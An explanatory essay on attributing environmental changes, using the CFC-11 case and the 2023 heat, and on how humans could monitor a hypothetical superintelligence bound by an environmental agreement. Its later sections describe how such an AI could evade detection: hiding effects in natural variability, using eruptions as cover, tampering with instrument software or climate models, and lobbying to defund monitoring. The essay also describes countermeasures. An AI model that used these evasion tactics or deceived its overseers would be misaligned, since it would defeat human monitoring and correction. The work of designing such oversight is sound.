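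They then have to test whether the remainder of 0.25 °C is unusual. If the four figures have standard errors of 0.05, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.04 °C, the remainder has a standard error of about 0.09 °C, the square root of the sum of their squares. Ordinary weather that none of the known influences explains might add a further uncertainty of 0.1 °C in any one year, and combining the two in the same way gives about 0.14 °C. The remainder is only 1.8 times that, so chance alone would produce one at least as large, in either direction, in about one year in 15.

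If the remainder averaged 0.25 °C over three years and each year's weather was independent of the last, the weather would contribute an error of only about 0.06 °C. The total error would fall to 0.11 °C, and chance would produce a remainder this large only about once in 45 times. The errors in the subtracted amounts do not average out in this way, because an investigator who underestimates human warming will probably do so every year.

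Investigators should also use data from earlier years to estimate the effects of known influences. If they estimated El Niño's effect from the same hot year they were trying to explain, they could attribute some of the unexplained heat to El Niño and underestimate the remainder.

If the remainder is still unusual, investigators list every possible cause, including dull ones such as a faulty instrument. For each cause, they ask what else they should observe if it were the right one. The most useful observations are those that would differ depending on the cause.

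### Why an unexplained remainder does not identify a culprit

Suppose investigators think that an overlooked natural cause is 20 times as likely as the AI to be behind the warming. Evidence changes these odds according to a simple rule:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if the AI did it) ÷ P(evidence if nature did it)

P stands for probability, and the result of the division is the likelihood ratio. If the AI and the natural cause would each produce a remainder of this size with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 20. Chance would produce it with probability of about 0.02, so the remainder is strong evidence that something caused the warming, but it doesn't favor the AI over the natural cause.

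A probability of 0.9 is also too favorable to the accusation. If an accuser says only that the AI did something unknown, which might have disturbed any one of 100 quantities, the probability that it disturbed this one is about 0.01. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1 in 90, and the warming would make it less likely that the AI was responsible. A superintelligence could cause almost any change, so blaming it without saying how explains very little.

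Investigators can look for evidence that would be more likely under one explanation than the other. They might check whether the warming rises and falls with the AI's traffic near the Moon. Suppose they would find such a link with a probability of 0.8 if the AI were responsible and 0.05 if the cause were natural. Finding it would multiply the original odds of 1 to 20 by 16. The odds would then be 16 to 20, a 44 per cent probability that the AI is responsible. A second, independent observation that was five times as likely if the AI were responsible would raise this to 80 per cent. If they looked for the link and did not find it, the original odds would instead fall to about 1 to 95.

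Ruling out the other known causes does not prove that the AI caused the change either. Suppose investigators give a slow swing in ocean conditions a 50 per cent chance of being the cause, human pollution 30, a faulty instrument 10, the AI 2, and something nobody has thought of 8. If they rule out the first three, the probability that the AI is the cause rises to only 20 per cent, and the probability of a cause nobody has thought of rises to 80. Investigators who left that last possibility off their list would wrongly conclude that the AI was certainly the cause.

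### The banned refrigerant CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, so countries agreed under the 1987 Montreal Protocol to end its production by 2010. They reported almost no production after 2006. Old foam and equipment still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk as the supply ran down.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was declining more slowly than expected. Its concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, although scientists had predicted that the decline would speed up then. By 2015–2017 it was falling by only 1.0 part per trillion a year. A simple model of the atmosphere suggested that emissions had risen by 13,000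 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016.

The researchers considered several explanations and looked for evidence that would separate them.

| Possible cause | What else it should produce | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty instrument | A slowdown in only one set of measurements | The slowdown appeared in all three measurement systems of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency |
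| Slower mixing of air between the hemispheres | Similar changes in other long-lived gases | No other gas changed as much or for as long |
| A change in stratospheric circulation | A slower decline, but no lasting rise in the north–south difference | The difference rose by 50 per cent |
| Faster leaks from old foam | An early rise in developed countries, where most of the foam was | US emissions fell from 2008 to 2014 |
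| Unreported production | More of the gas in the north, arriving with other industrial pollution | Both appeared after 2012 |

They also considered accidental production during the manufacture of other chemicals, but expected the amount to be small and factories to capture most of it.

Changes in atmospheric circulation were the hardest explanation to rule out. CFC-11 breaks down mainly in the stratosphere, so if winds carry less of it there, the gas lasts longer and its concentration falls more slowly, even if emissions don't rise. In 2016 the team was still asking in conference talks whether such changes explained the slowdown. The researchers then put recorded winds into two detailed models of the atmosphere. The simulated concentration fell too quickly when they held emissions constant after 2012, and too slowly when they added the full increase of 13,000 tonnes. They concluded that emissions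 had risen, but perhaps by only half as much as the simple model suggested.

The strongest clue to the source came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from Asia in autumn. Two other industrial gases had risen and fallen together there every autumn since 2009. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. The researchers traced the winds back from the most polluted samples and found that the air had passed over eastern Asia. A change in the stratosphere is very unlikely to have made CFC-11 rise and fall with industrial pollution.

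Hawaii was too far away to show which part of eastern Asia the gas came from. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They combined these with simulations of how plumes of pollution travel, as members of the team explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The increase in eastern China was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, according to Axios' *China is the source of a long-banned, ozone-destroying chemical, researchers find*.

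Air measurements had shown where the CFC-11 came from, and independent investigations showed what people were using it for. After the 2018 paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, looked into China's foam industry and found widespread illegal use of the gas, as it recalls in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Reporters from the New York Times also found evidence against small factories.

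China began inspections in late 2018, before Rigby and colleagues published their result. Inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, far less than the air measurements implied. But global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000. Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 5,000 tonnes, some 10,000 below their 2014–2017 level. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 stopped varying in step with the other industrial gases.

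The order of events also pointed to new production. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process also yields a related gas, CFC-12. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 had been higher than expected after 2013, and they fell a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did. We would expect this delay if factories stopped making CFC-11 while foam producers were still using up their stocks. Leaks from old buildings would not explain why emissions of the other two gases fell first.

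Emissions began to rise around 2013, but scientists did not publish the evidence until May 2018 or locate the main source until May 2019. This delay did limited damage. A UN-backed assessment estimated that the illegal emissions had probably set back the ozone layer's recovery by one year, according to The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say* (2023). Scientists had feared a setback of up to ten years if the emissions continued. However, new foam may have trapped between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of the gas by 2020, which will leak out slowly. Montzka told the newspaper that a large store could set back the recovery by a few more years.

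Scientists still haven't found all the sources. The 2018 paper allowed that the global rise might have been only half of 13,000 tonnes, in which case eastern China's 7,000 would have accounted for all of it. Later work with better corrections for the winds again put the rise at about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 7,000, so some of the gas probably came from elsewhere. NASA reports that gaps in the monitoring network have kept scientists from locating the rest. Emissions were also higher than expected in several developed regions, where nobody has found evidence of unreported production. It would be wrong to blame eastern China for the remaining emissions just because it produced the part that scientists have traced.

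### The unexpected heat of 2023

The global temperature in 2023 beat the 2016 record by 0.17 °C, the largest margin in 140 years, according to *Ел Ниньо и спадът на серния диоксид предизвикаха рекордните температури 2023-2025*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg. About 0.13 °C of that margin was predictable from seven years of warming at the 1970–2014 rate of about 0.18 °C a decade. But scientists had expected a cooler year, because 2016 had followed a strong El Niño, while the El Niño of 2023 emerged only that summer.

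The analysis that Dir.bg describes measures excess heat against a smooth curve fitted to temperatures from 1970 to 2022 and extended to 2025. The factors it examines explain most of the excess in 2024 but only half in 2023.

El Niño, the obvious explanation, added only about 0.07 °C to global temperature in 2023, according to an estimate in *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo* (2024) based on earlier El Niños. In January 2023, *Very early warning of a moderate-to-strong El Niño in 2023* (2023) had estimated that the coming event would make the globe about 0.25 °C warmer than in 2022, but it forecast the peak for 2024 because global temperature lags the Pacific by two to five months.

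The heat of 2025 was further evidence that El Niño could not be the whole explanation. The Pacific had entered its cooling phase, La Niña, yet 2025 was almost as hot as 2023 and hotter than every El Niño year before 2023 (Roston 2026, *Scientists confirm 2025 as 3rd hottest year on record despite cooling phase*). If El Niño had caused all the excess heat, the temperature should have dropped much further.

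The Sun was also near the peak of its 11-year cycle. But based on the earlier simulation of a fainter Sun, the Earth should warm by less than 0.1 °C from the cycle's minimum to its maximum.

Scientists disagree about whether the 2022 underwater eruption of Hunga Tonga warmed or cooled the Earth. An eruption can do both, because its sulphur particles reflect sunlight while its water vapour traps heat. Eos' *The Past 3 Years Have Been the Three Hottest on Record* (2026) reports that Berkeley Earth, a research organisation that tracks global temperature, thinks the eruption may have added some warmth but calls for more research. The analysis in Dir.bg concludes that the eruption had a cooling effect.

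Berkeley Earth also suspects cleaner ship fuel and a loss of clouds. Sulphur pollution from ships had cooled the Earth by reflecting sunlight and making low clouds brighter, but rules introduced in 2020 cut that pollution. If the rules were an important cause, the extra heat should be strongest near busy shipping routes. The 2024 paper on the temperature surge attributes the surge to a record-low albedo, the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects. El Niño explains hardly any of the drop in albedo, since its effect on albedo added only about a tenth as much warmth in 2023 as its direct effect.

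But the loss of clouds, unlike a volcanic eruption, could itself have been caused by cleaner air, natural variability or global warming. An analyst who added the full effect of cleaner fuel to the full effect of lost clouds could therefore count the same heat twice. The cause of the cloud loss also affects forecasts, because if warming removes clouds, future emissions will heat the Earth more than many models predict.

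The size of the excess is also uncertain because it depends on the assumed rate of underlying warming. At 0.18 °C a decade, the Earth would have warmed by 0.16 °C between 2014 and 2023. At 0.27 °C a decade, an invented figure, it would have warmed by 0.24 °C. The higher rate would reduce the excess by 0.08 °C, slightly more than El Niño's estimated contribution in 2023.

The cause of the three hot years is only partly settled. Robert Rohde, Berkeley Earth's chief scientist, said in January 2026 that they did not fit the steady trend of the previous 50 years (KIOS, *Scientists call another near-record hot year a 'warning shot'*, 2026). He named ship pollution, the solar peak and perhaps the volcano as contributors. In the same report, Samantha Burgess of Copernicus, the European climate service, called fossil fuels the overwhelming culprit. The two statements are compatible, because fossil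 fuels explain nearly all the warming since the nineteenth century, while Rohde's additional factors explain why these years were hotter than the trend.

The heat has also continued. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) gave 2026 a 67 per cent chance of becoming the warmest year on record. Associated Press' *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal* (2026) reported that November was as hot as many climate models had expected that month to be seven or eight years later. The continued heat makes it harder to treat 2023 as a freak year, but it does not show how much each cause contributed.

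### What made CFC-11 easier to trace

CFC-11 has no significant natural source, so finding more of it than old equipment could release was already evidence of human activity. Scientists can also trace its plumes back upwind. Warming is harder to trace to a cause, because a tenth of a degree from El Niño looks the same on a thermometer as a tenth from cleaner ship fuel, although maps of where the warming occurred can help separate them.

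The treaty also provided a clear baseline, because legal production should have been close to zero. No one had an equally firm figure for how warm 2023 should have been. The explanations for CFC-11 were largely alternatives to one another, whereas all the proposed causes of the 2023 heat could have acted at once, so scientists had to estimate how much each contributed. That is much harder than finding one main source.

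An AI's emissions of an unusual metal would resemble the CFC-11 case, but its waste heat would be more like the 2023 case. If a superintelligence had been working near the Earth in 2023, people could have blamed it for half of that year's excess heat just because they couldn't fully explain it.

The agreement could make investigations easier by banning some substances outright, so that any amount above the background would be suspicious. Humans would also need monitoring stations throughout the region. The instruments at Gosan and Hateruma happened to be close enough to eastern China for scientists to identify it as a source, but there were too few stations elsewhere to find the remaining sources.

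The fall in CFC-11 emissions after China's crackdown suggests another test: asking the AI to pause a suspected activity. Suppose humans choose 10 weeks out of 20 at random for the pauses, and the 10 lowest readings all come from those weeks. If the activity had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 184,756. The test would suit sunlight or infrared, but not quantities that change slowly, such as ocean temperature. A negative result would not clear the AI completely, because the harm might come from an activity that it had not paused.

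## When the suspected party can hide its effects

A superintelligence that wanted to break the agreement could study every method of detection beforehand and choose the harm least likely to be found. Natural causes of environmental change do not adapt to avoid detection. The factories that made illegal CFC-11 did not report it, but there is no sign that they tried to disguise the gas once it was in the air.

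### Hiding in natural variability

Optimal fingerprinting gives little weight to patterns that naturally vary a lot, so an AI could try to concentrate its effects in them. If observers sort natural variability into patterns that vary independently of one another, a standard test for any kind of change uses the statistic

χ² = d₁²/σ₁² + d₂²/σ₂² + …

where d₁ is the change along the first pattern and σ₁ is that pattern's natural standard deviation. A shift of 0.5 °C adds 1 to χ² (chi-square) if the pattern's natural standard deviation is 0.5 °C, but 100 if it is 0.05 °C.

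Observers who test a single pattern and accept a 5 per cent false-alarm rate need a χ² above 3.84 to report a shift. They would detect the shift only about 17 per cent of the time with the noisy pattern, but almost always with the quiet one. If they tested 20 patterns together, chance alone would bring χ² to about 20 on average and the threshold would rise to 31.4, so adding 1 to χ² would make almost no difference.

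The best disguise would be to imitate a natural pattern that varies slowly as well as widely. An imitation of El Niño would look odd if it lasted ten years, but some natural swings in the oceans last for decades, and the instrumental record contains too few of them to show what a normal one looks like.

But an AI could not choose its pattern of effects freely, because each activity has its own physical effects. In the earlier invented example, a standard amount of shade changed the surface temperature by −1 and the stratosphere's by −0.3, while a standard amount of greenhouse gas changed them by +1 and −1. An AI could hide the surface cooling by adding a standard amount of greenhouse gas, but the stratosphere would then cool by 1.3 instead of 0.3, making the shade easier to detect there. Adding reflecting particles wouldn't help, because they would only cancel the effects of the greenhouse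 gas. To cancel the effect of shade on ten unrelated quantities, an AI would generally need ten other activities with different patterns, each in the right amount.

### Hiding behind an eruption

A large eruption would give an AI a chance to release its own particles. *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding to observe stratospheric aerosol* (Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues, 2026) puts the sulphur dioxide from Mount Pinatubo in 1991 at 15 to 20 million tonnes. The 5-million-tonne difference is as large as a year's release in the geoengineering simulations by Lo and colleagues. If an AI had added a few million tonnes on the day of the eruption, scientists would probably have attributed them to the volcano.

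A superintelligence could not hide its particle releases behind a volcanic eruption for long. Natural particles stay in the stratosphere for only one or two years, according to *Feasibility of Space-Based Monitoring for Governance of Solar Radiation Management Activities* (2010), a presentation by Smith, Wickman and other engineers at the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation. If the average is one year, an eruption of 18 million tonnes would leave the equivalent of about 0.3 million tonnes after four years. An AI that released 1 million tonnes a year would keep about 1 million tonnes aloft, three times as much, and observers would notice that the amount had stopped falling.

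The engineers also considered how people might hide a small test. The testers could release particles between satellite passes, or use the weather or a second kind of particle as cover. These tricks would be easier for an AI that could calculate the satellites' orbits and forecast the winds better than any human.

### Solar geoengineering in secret

The closest human case is undeclared solar geoengineering. Nobody is known to have done this on a large scale, but researchers have studied whether anyone could.

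A programme large enough to change the climate would be hard to hide. *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* (Smith, Alberola and colleagues, 2026) argues that other countries would discover such a programme long before it affected them. Satellites that already monitor sulphur from individual sources could detect the plumes soon after release, and observers could spot the aircraft. Physics World's *Could an anti global warming atmospheric spraying program really work* gives an estimate of 4,000 flights in the first year, by airliner-sized aircraft at unusual heights. SRM360's *Security Primer 1* (2026) adds that airbases would need unusual ground equipment.

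These clues come from the machinery rather than the climate, so they would be useful against an AI only if people knew what machinery to look for. A superintelligence might not need aircraft, but it would still have to move millions of tonnes of material into the stratosphere.

Small tests are much easier to conceal. In *Satellite and Model Data to Inform Solar Radiation Modification Techniques*, the final report of the European Space Agency's STATISTICS project, Li and Boucher (2026) conclude that current instruments could plausibly miss small experiments and the early stages of a deployment. They expect that even a large test would first be noticed through intelligence, such as records of aircraft movements, which would tell scientists where to point their instruments.

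The project also studied CAIRT, a proposed satellite instrument that would look sideways through the edge of the atmosphere and recognise sulphur dioxide by the infrared it emits. The researchers simulated both the instrument and the releases. They used a climate model of a geoengineering programme that starts in 2034, sampled the simulated sulphur dioxide along the satellite's path, blurred the results to match the instrument's resolution and added its expected errors.

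In Sellitto and colleagues' fuller account of the simulation, the air along one stretch of orbit contained 0.5 tonnes of sulphur dioxide near one release latitude and 3.4 tonnes near another. The simulated instrument measured 0.4 and 3.1 tonnes. These amounts cover only the parts of the plumes that the satellite crossed. The whole programme had released up to 200 tonnes by then, a tiny amount compared with an eruption. Sellitto and colleagues say the instrument could detect a release within hours or days, but they did not test its speed directly because they used monthly averages from the climate model.

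A referee asked why anyone should care about releases too small to affect the climate. Sellitto (2026), in *Reply to reviewers of the manuscript*, answered that small experiments are a first step toward larger deployments and are possible with today's technology. The Aerospace engineers similarly warned in 2010 that by the time a full programme was obvious, it would be too late for diplomacy.

The European Space Agency did not select CAIRT for funding, and each kind of existing satellite instrument has limitations. Those that measure sunlight through the atmosphere at sunrise and sunset are sensitive, but they cover few places each day. Laser instruments cover only a narrow track and can't identify what the particles are made of. Infrared instruments pointed straight down can identify sulphate particles but provide little information about their height. According to the exchange between Sellitto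 and the referee, a sunrise-and-sunset instrument could certainly detect a programme releasing 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year. But in the first month, with only a twelfth of that released, the effect would be indistinguishable from natural variability.

### NOAA's balloons

Balloons can detect smaller amounts of aerosol than satellites can, at least where they fly. NOAA's Balloon Baseline Stratospheric Aerosol Profiles project (B2SAP) began regular flights in 2020 with 24 launches from Boulder, Colorado, according to NOAA's *About B2SAP*. Each balloon carries an instrument that draws in air and shines a laser through it. Particles in the air scatter the light, which reveals their number and size.

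Flavelle (2024), in *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering*, describes what would happen after a suspicious reading. NOAA would mount a very sensitive sulphur dioxide detector on one of NASA's high-altitude aircraft and try to reach the plume within three weeks. Sandia National Laboratories has an algorithm, built and tested with data from the Pinatubo eruption, that estimates a plume's size and origin. The balloon project cost less than 1 million dollars a year, and each aircraft flight might have cost more than that. In 2024 the United States was still years away from a working system, partly because scientists needed three to five years of regular balloon launches to learn what was normal.

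The network has since grown. In November 2026, NOAA's *B2SAP Locations* listed eight sites or pairs of sites as active, from northern Alaska to Antarctica, with plans for 48 to 64 launches a year. Balloons go up every two or three weeks from Boulder, but only about once a season from most of the other sites and once a year from Antarctica. These records would eventually show a lasting increase in particles, but a small plume could easily pass between launches.

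The project's future depends partly on politics. Eos reported that the Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have eliminated NOAA's climate laboratories. If an AI could persuade a government to stop funding the balloons, it would not need to tamper with them.

### Influence over instruments and models

An AI could also exploit what the instruments can't measure. NOAA's balloons count particles down to 140 nanometres in diameter. NOAA's *New measurements reveal surprising abundance of stratospheric nanoparticles* (2026) reports that scientists using a research aircraft found many smaller particles, mostly under 110 nanometres, in the lowest part of the stratosphere. These particles provide up to 90 per cent of the surface on which chemical reactions can take place, including some that affect ozone. Most satellites and balloons had missed them, and a climate model did not reproduce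 them correctly.

Nobody had tried to hide these particles. An AI that deliberately released particles of the same size might damage the ozone layer before the balloons detected anything unusual. Secretly cooling the Earth this way would be harder, because such small particles reflect little sunlight until they grow, and then the instruments could count them.

An AI with access to an instrument's software could also falsify its readings by adding only a slow drift. Ordinary disagreement between instruments would help to disguise the drift. *Global and systematic stratospheric aerosol number and size distributions from the NOAA* (2026) compares the balloon data with a satellite-based record. A referee pointed out that the typical values at Boulder differ by a factor of two or more, and asked for independent checks of the balloon instrument. If unaltered measurements can differ by that much,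 a false change of 20 per cent might not arouse suspicion.

The AI could leave the measurements untouched and influence the climate models instead. Suppose a model put the natural standard deviation of the quiet pattern in the earlier example at 0.25 °C, when the true value is 0.05 °C. A shift of 0.5 °C would then add 4 to χ² instead of 100, and observers would think it could easily be natural. They should therefore choose their models and estimates of natural variability before the agreement begins. They may have to refuse better models that the AI offers later, even ones that forecast the weather perfectly, because perfect weather forecasts don't show that a model is right about how much the oceans vary over a century.

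### Evidence that is hard to fake

Energy conservation makes a large deception harder. The sunlight reaching the Earth, minus the sunlight it reflects and the infrared it emits, must equal the heat it gains. Different instruments measure each of these, so a false value for one should disagree with the others.

An AI might reduce the sunlight the Earth absorbs by 0.5 watts per square metre and alter the solar instruments to hide this. The Earth would then absorb about 8 × 10²¹ fewer joules of sunlight a year. If this lasted ten years and nearly all the missing energy came from the top 2,000 metres of the ocean, that water would be about 0.03 °C cooler than otherwise. Water shrinks as it cools, so the sea would also be roughly a centimetre lower. To hide these effects, the AI would also have to falsify readings from ocean thermometers, sea-level satellites and tide gauges. It could instead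 replace the lost energy with infrared, which would largely prevent the cooling, but then people could look for the infrared.

Measurement error limits what this check can detect. If the measurements of incoming sunlight, reflected sunlight and emitted infrared each had an independent error of 0.3 watts per square metre, their combined error would be about 0.5 watts per square metre, as large as the deficit itself. An AI could therefore hide a small theft within the error, but not a large one.

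Having records from several instruments helps only if the instruments are independent. If six instruments each have an independent 30 per cent chance of revealing a deception, at least one will reveal it 88 per cent of the time. If all six run the same software and the AI has altered that software, the chance may be no better than 30 per cent.

Old records are harder to change than new ones. Before the agreement starts, humans could copy the raw measurements and store them in several places, on paper or film as well as on computers. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single digit. Cryptographers believe nobody can find a different file with the same code, but they can't rule out that a superintelligence could, so the physical copies would still matter. Sealed flasks of air and stored ice cores would be better still, because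 scientists could measure them again with new instruments.

Simple instruments are valuable for a similar reason. A glass thermometer has no software, and anyone can test it in melting ice. A tide gauge can be a float in a pipe. These instruments are too crude to detect the smallest changes, but they could reveal a large difference between the real climate and the readings from more sensitive instruments.

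Observers can detect much smaller activities from close up. The Aerospace engineers estimated that 1 tonne of sulphur released in the stratosphere would produce about 1,000 particles per cubic centimetre after an hour, but only 100 after ten hours. No telescope on Earth could resolve the 1-kilometre collector, but a modest telescope on a probe 100,000 kilometres away could, because the collector would span about 2 arcseconds. The agreement should therefore let humans send their own probes to inspect the AI's machinery, with cameras and computers that the AI did not design.

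### Choosing tests when the other side responds

Mathematicians use inspection games to study what an inspector should do when the other party knows the rules and will react to them. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty applied them to arms control and environmental agreements in *Compliance Quantified* (1996). An inspector with limited time has to choose what to check, and a party that wants to cheat will do it in whatever way the inspector is least likely to detect.

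Suppose humans have one suitable telescope. Each night they can point it at the AI's collectors near the Sun or at its machinery near the Earth. The AI can cheat in either place. The table gives invented probabilities that the humans detect the cheating.

| | AI cheats near the Sun | AI cheats near the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Humans watch near the Sun | 0.9 | 0 |
| Humans watch near the Earth | 0 | 0.6 |

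If the humans always watch the same place, the AI will cheat undetected in the other. If they toss a coin to choose, it will cheat near the Earth, where they have a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. They do best when the AI is equally likely to be caught in both places. Let q be the probability that they watch near the Sun. Then 0.9q = 0.6(1 − q), which gives q = 0.4. They should watch near the Earth on the other 60 per cent of nights, because their telescope is less reliable there. They will then have a 36 per cent chance of detecting the AI wherever it cheats.

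Punishing every theft the humans detected would be enough to deter theft, even in the mild-punishment case of the earlier extension of Thompson's model, where deterrence required punishing one theft in three. The humans could announce their odds in advance, as long as the AI could not predict the choice on any given night. They should use physical dice, since a superintelligence might be able to predict a computer's random numbers or a person's habits.

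An AI can also plan around the observers' choice of statistical test. Suppose the agreement measures harm by adding the changes along two independent patterns, whose natural standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05 °C. An AI that wants to cause 0.5 °C of harm in total, and can divide it freely between the patterns, would add the least to χ², just 0.99, by putting 0.495 °C in the noisy pattern and 0.005 °C in the quiet one. Observers who tested only the quiet pattern would then be looking for a change one tenth the size of its natural standard deviation.

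If the observers tested the sum instead, the harm would add

H²/σ_H² = 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.05²) = 0.99,

where H is the total harm and σ_H is the natural standard deviation of the sum. This result is the same however the AI divides the harm. A test of the quiet pattern would be far better against a careless party and far worse against a careful one, so observers should use both. A value of 0.99 is still too low for reliable detection. They could raise it by measuring something that naturally varies less, such as the sunlight itself.

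Li and Boucher recommend working out how large each kind of geoengineering must be before instruments can detect it, so that governments know what might go unnoticed. Reflective proposes modelling the effects of many possible releases for the same purpose. Someone planning a secret release could use these results to stay below the detection limit. Keeping the results secret would hinder a human, but a superintelligence could probably calculate them for itself, so humans would lose little by publishing them.

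The main weakness of these games is that the inspector must know what the other side can do. In the telescope example, the AI can cheat in two places. If it had found a third that no human had thought of, the calculated odds would not help.

### How much an AI could hide

Some people might conclude that judging a superintelligence by its effects on the environment is hopeless, because it would know the threshold of every test and could stay just below it. It might also cause harm that humans could not recognise, or persuade the people who read the instruments that nothing was wrong. On this view, an environment that looks undisturbed is almost no evidence that the AI kept its agreement, because it would look the same to humans if the AI had hidden its effects.

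The argument that a superintelligence could hide its effects is good for small harms but much weaker for large ones, because it would have to hide more from more instruments. Shade that reduced sunlight by 5 ppm could escape every existing instrument, but a reduction of 1 per cent would be obvious to anyone with a sound radiometer. To conceal the larger reduction, the AI would have to corrupt every such instrument, along with the ocean and sea-level records, or deceive everyone who used them. Research on geoengineering supports this distinction, although it assumes human operators with ordinary aircraft.

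Physical laws such as the conservation of energy limit how much harm an AI could hide, but only if some instruments remain beyond its control. If it controlled all of them, or everyone who reported their results, nobody would have reliable measurements to check. Humans should keep a set of older instruments that the AI has never built, repaired or programmed, even if it offers them much better ones.

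## Detecting many harms that are each too small to notice

An AI could do great damage through many activities that are each too small to detect. If 1,000 collectors each took 5 ppm of the Earth's sunlight, the total loss would be 0.5 per cent. Observers would notice that loss, even though they couldn't detect the dimming from one collector, because a radiometer measures all the missing light at once. Harm is harder to detect when the AI spreads it over many places or many years, because observers then have to add it up themselves.

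The AI might also deny that it had broken the agreement, on the grounds that none of its activities, taken alone, had made anyone noticeably worse off. Philosophers have argued about this defence since the 1980s.

### Whether harmless acts can be wrong together

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A torturer turns a dial a thousand times. Each turn raises the current by too little for the victim to feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. In a second version, which New Statesman (2025) retells, a thousand torturers each press a button that turns each of a thousand victims' dials by one step. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

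In the first version of a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, a torturer turns a victim's dial a thousand times, and no single turn makes the pain noticeably worse. He can hardly excuse himself by saying that each turn was harmless, since he made all of them. The same is true of a single AI with a thousand activities. In the second version, a thousand torturers each turn every victim's dial once. This version matters if many AI systems make their own decisions, or if an AI's pollution adds to that of human factories.

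Parfit first proposed that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that this doesn't explain which acts belong to the set. One of many torturers could reply that his act made no difference and so was not part of what caused the pain. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, Parfit had already withdrawn the claim that we sometimes need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

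Nefsky also examines the philosopher Christopher Kutz's proposal that people are accountable for what a group does if they meant to contribute to its shared aim. AI systems carrying out one plan would meet that condition, unlike motorists who warm the climate. But someone can be accountable without having acted wrongly. In Kutz's example, one of two friends spreads a picnic blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology even though he did nothing wrong.

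Parfit also suggested that a harm can be real even if nobody perceives it. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises this issue about the many people who allegedly suffered slight, painless effects from the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds the idea hard to accept for pain, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. The idea is easier to accept for the environment, because sunlight that an AI has taken is missing whether or not anyone notices. An agreement that protects physical quantities therefore avoids part of the puzzle.

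### Kagan's thresholds and Nefsky's objection

Kagan argues that in every such case, some act must make a difference. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the order. But a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more. So on average, buying one chicken causes the suffering of one chicken. Kagan condemns the purchase if that suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating the chicken.

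The argument depends on the customer not knowing how many other people will buy chickens that day. Kagan grants that a customer who knew the number was exactly 66 could take the 67th without affecting the order. A superintelligence might often be in that position. If it could calculate how much shade a forest could stand, it could stop just short of that amount and claim that it had caused no expected harm. But it would have used up the margin that protected the forest from everyone else. If human pollution later killed the trees because that margin was gone, the superintelligence's shade would have made a difference.

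The torture machine has no obvious equivalent of the butcher's order, but Kagan argues that it must have a threshold too. The victim says he is not in pain when the machine is off and says he is in pain at full power. If no step changed how he felt, his answer would stay the same at every step, and he would still deny being in pain at full power. So at least one step must make a difference. Kagan applies the same reasoning to factories whose smoke gradually darkens the sky, a case very close to an AI's shade. If people call the sky blue at first and grey at the end, some release of smoke must have changed how it looked to them.

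Kagan concedes that the victim might never notice the change if he only compares neighbouring settings. Settings 66 and 67 might seem identical to each other, although only 67 feels different from having the machine off. This is another reason to compare each measurement with a fixed baseline.

The change might also be only in how often the victim reports mild discomfort, such as 11 times in 100 instead of 10. By our rough calculation, someone would have to question him about 7,500 times at each setting before that difference reached two standard errors. A threshold can therefore exist even if nobody could find it in practice.

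Nefsky is not convinced that any single contribution has to be decisive. In an example she adapts from Parfit, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man no more than an extra drop. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) explains her claim that any thresholds here are too vague for one drop ever to be decisive. Kagan's defenders reply that this leads to the sorites paradox, in which one grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap, yet enough grains do make one. Nefsky thinks everyone still has to solve that paradox, so it doesn't prove her wrong.

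Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's reasoning but did not show that Kagan's conclusion was false. He thinks the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case. However, the threshold need not be perceptible, so if only perceptible differences matter, crossing it might harm nobody.

Other philosophers have looked for a reason that does not depend on thresholds. Nefsky's dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that each act is one of the causes of the harm and brings it closer to happening. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* takes a similar view of cases with no sharp threshold.

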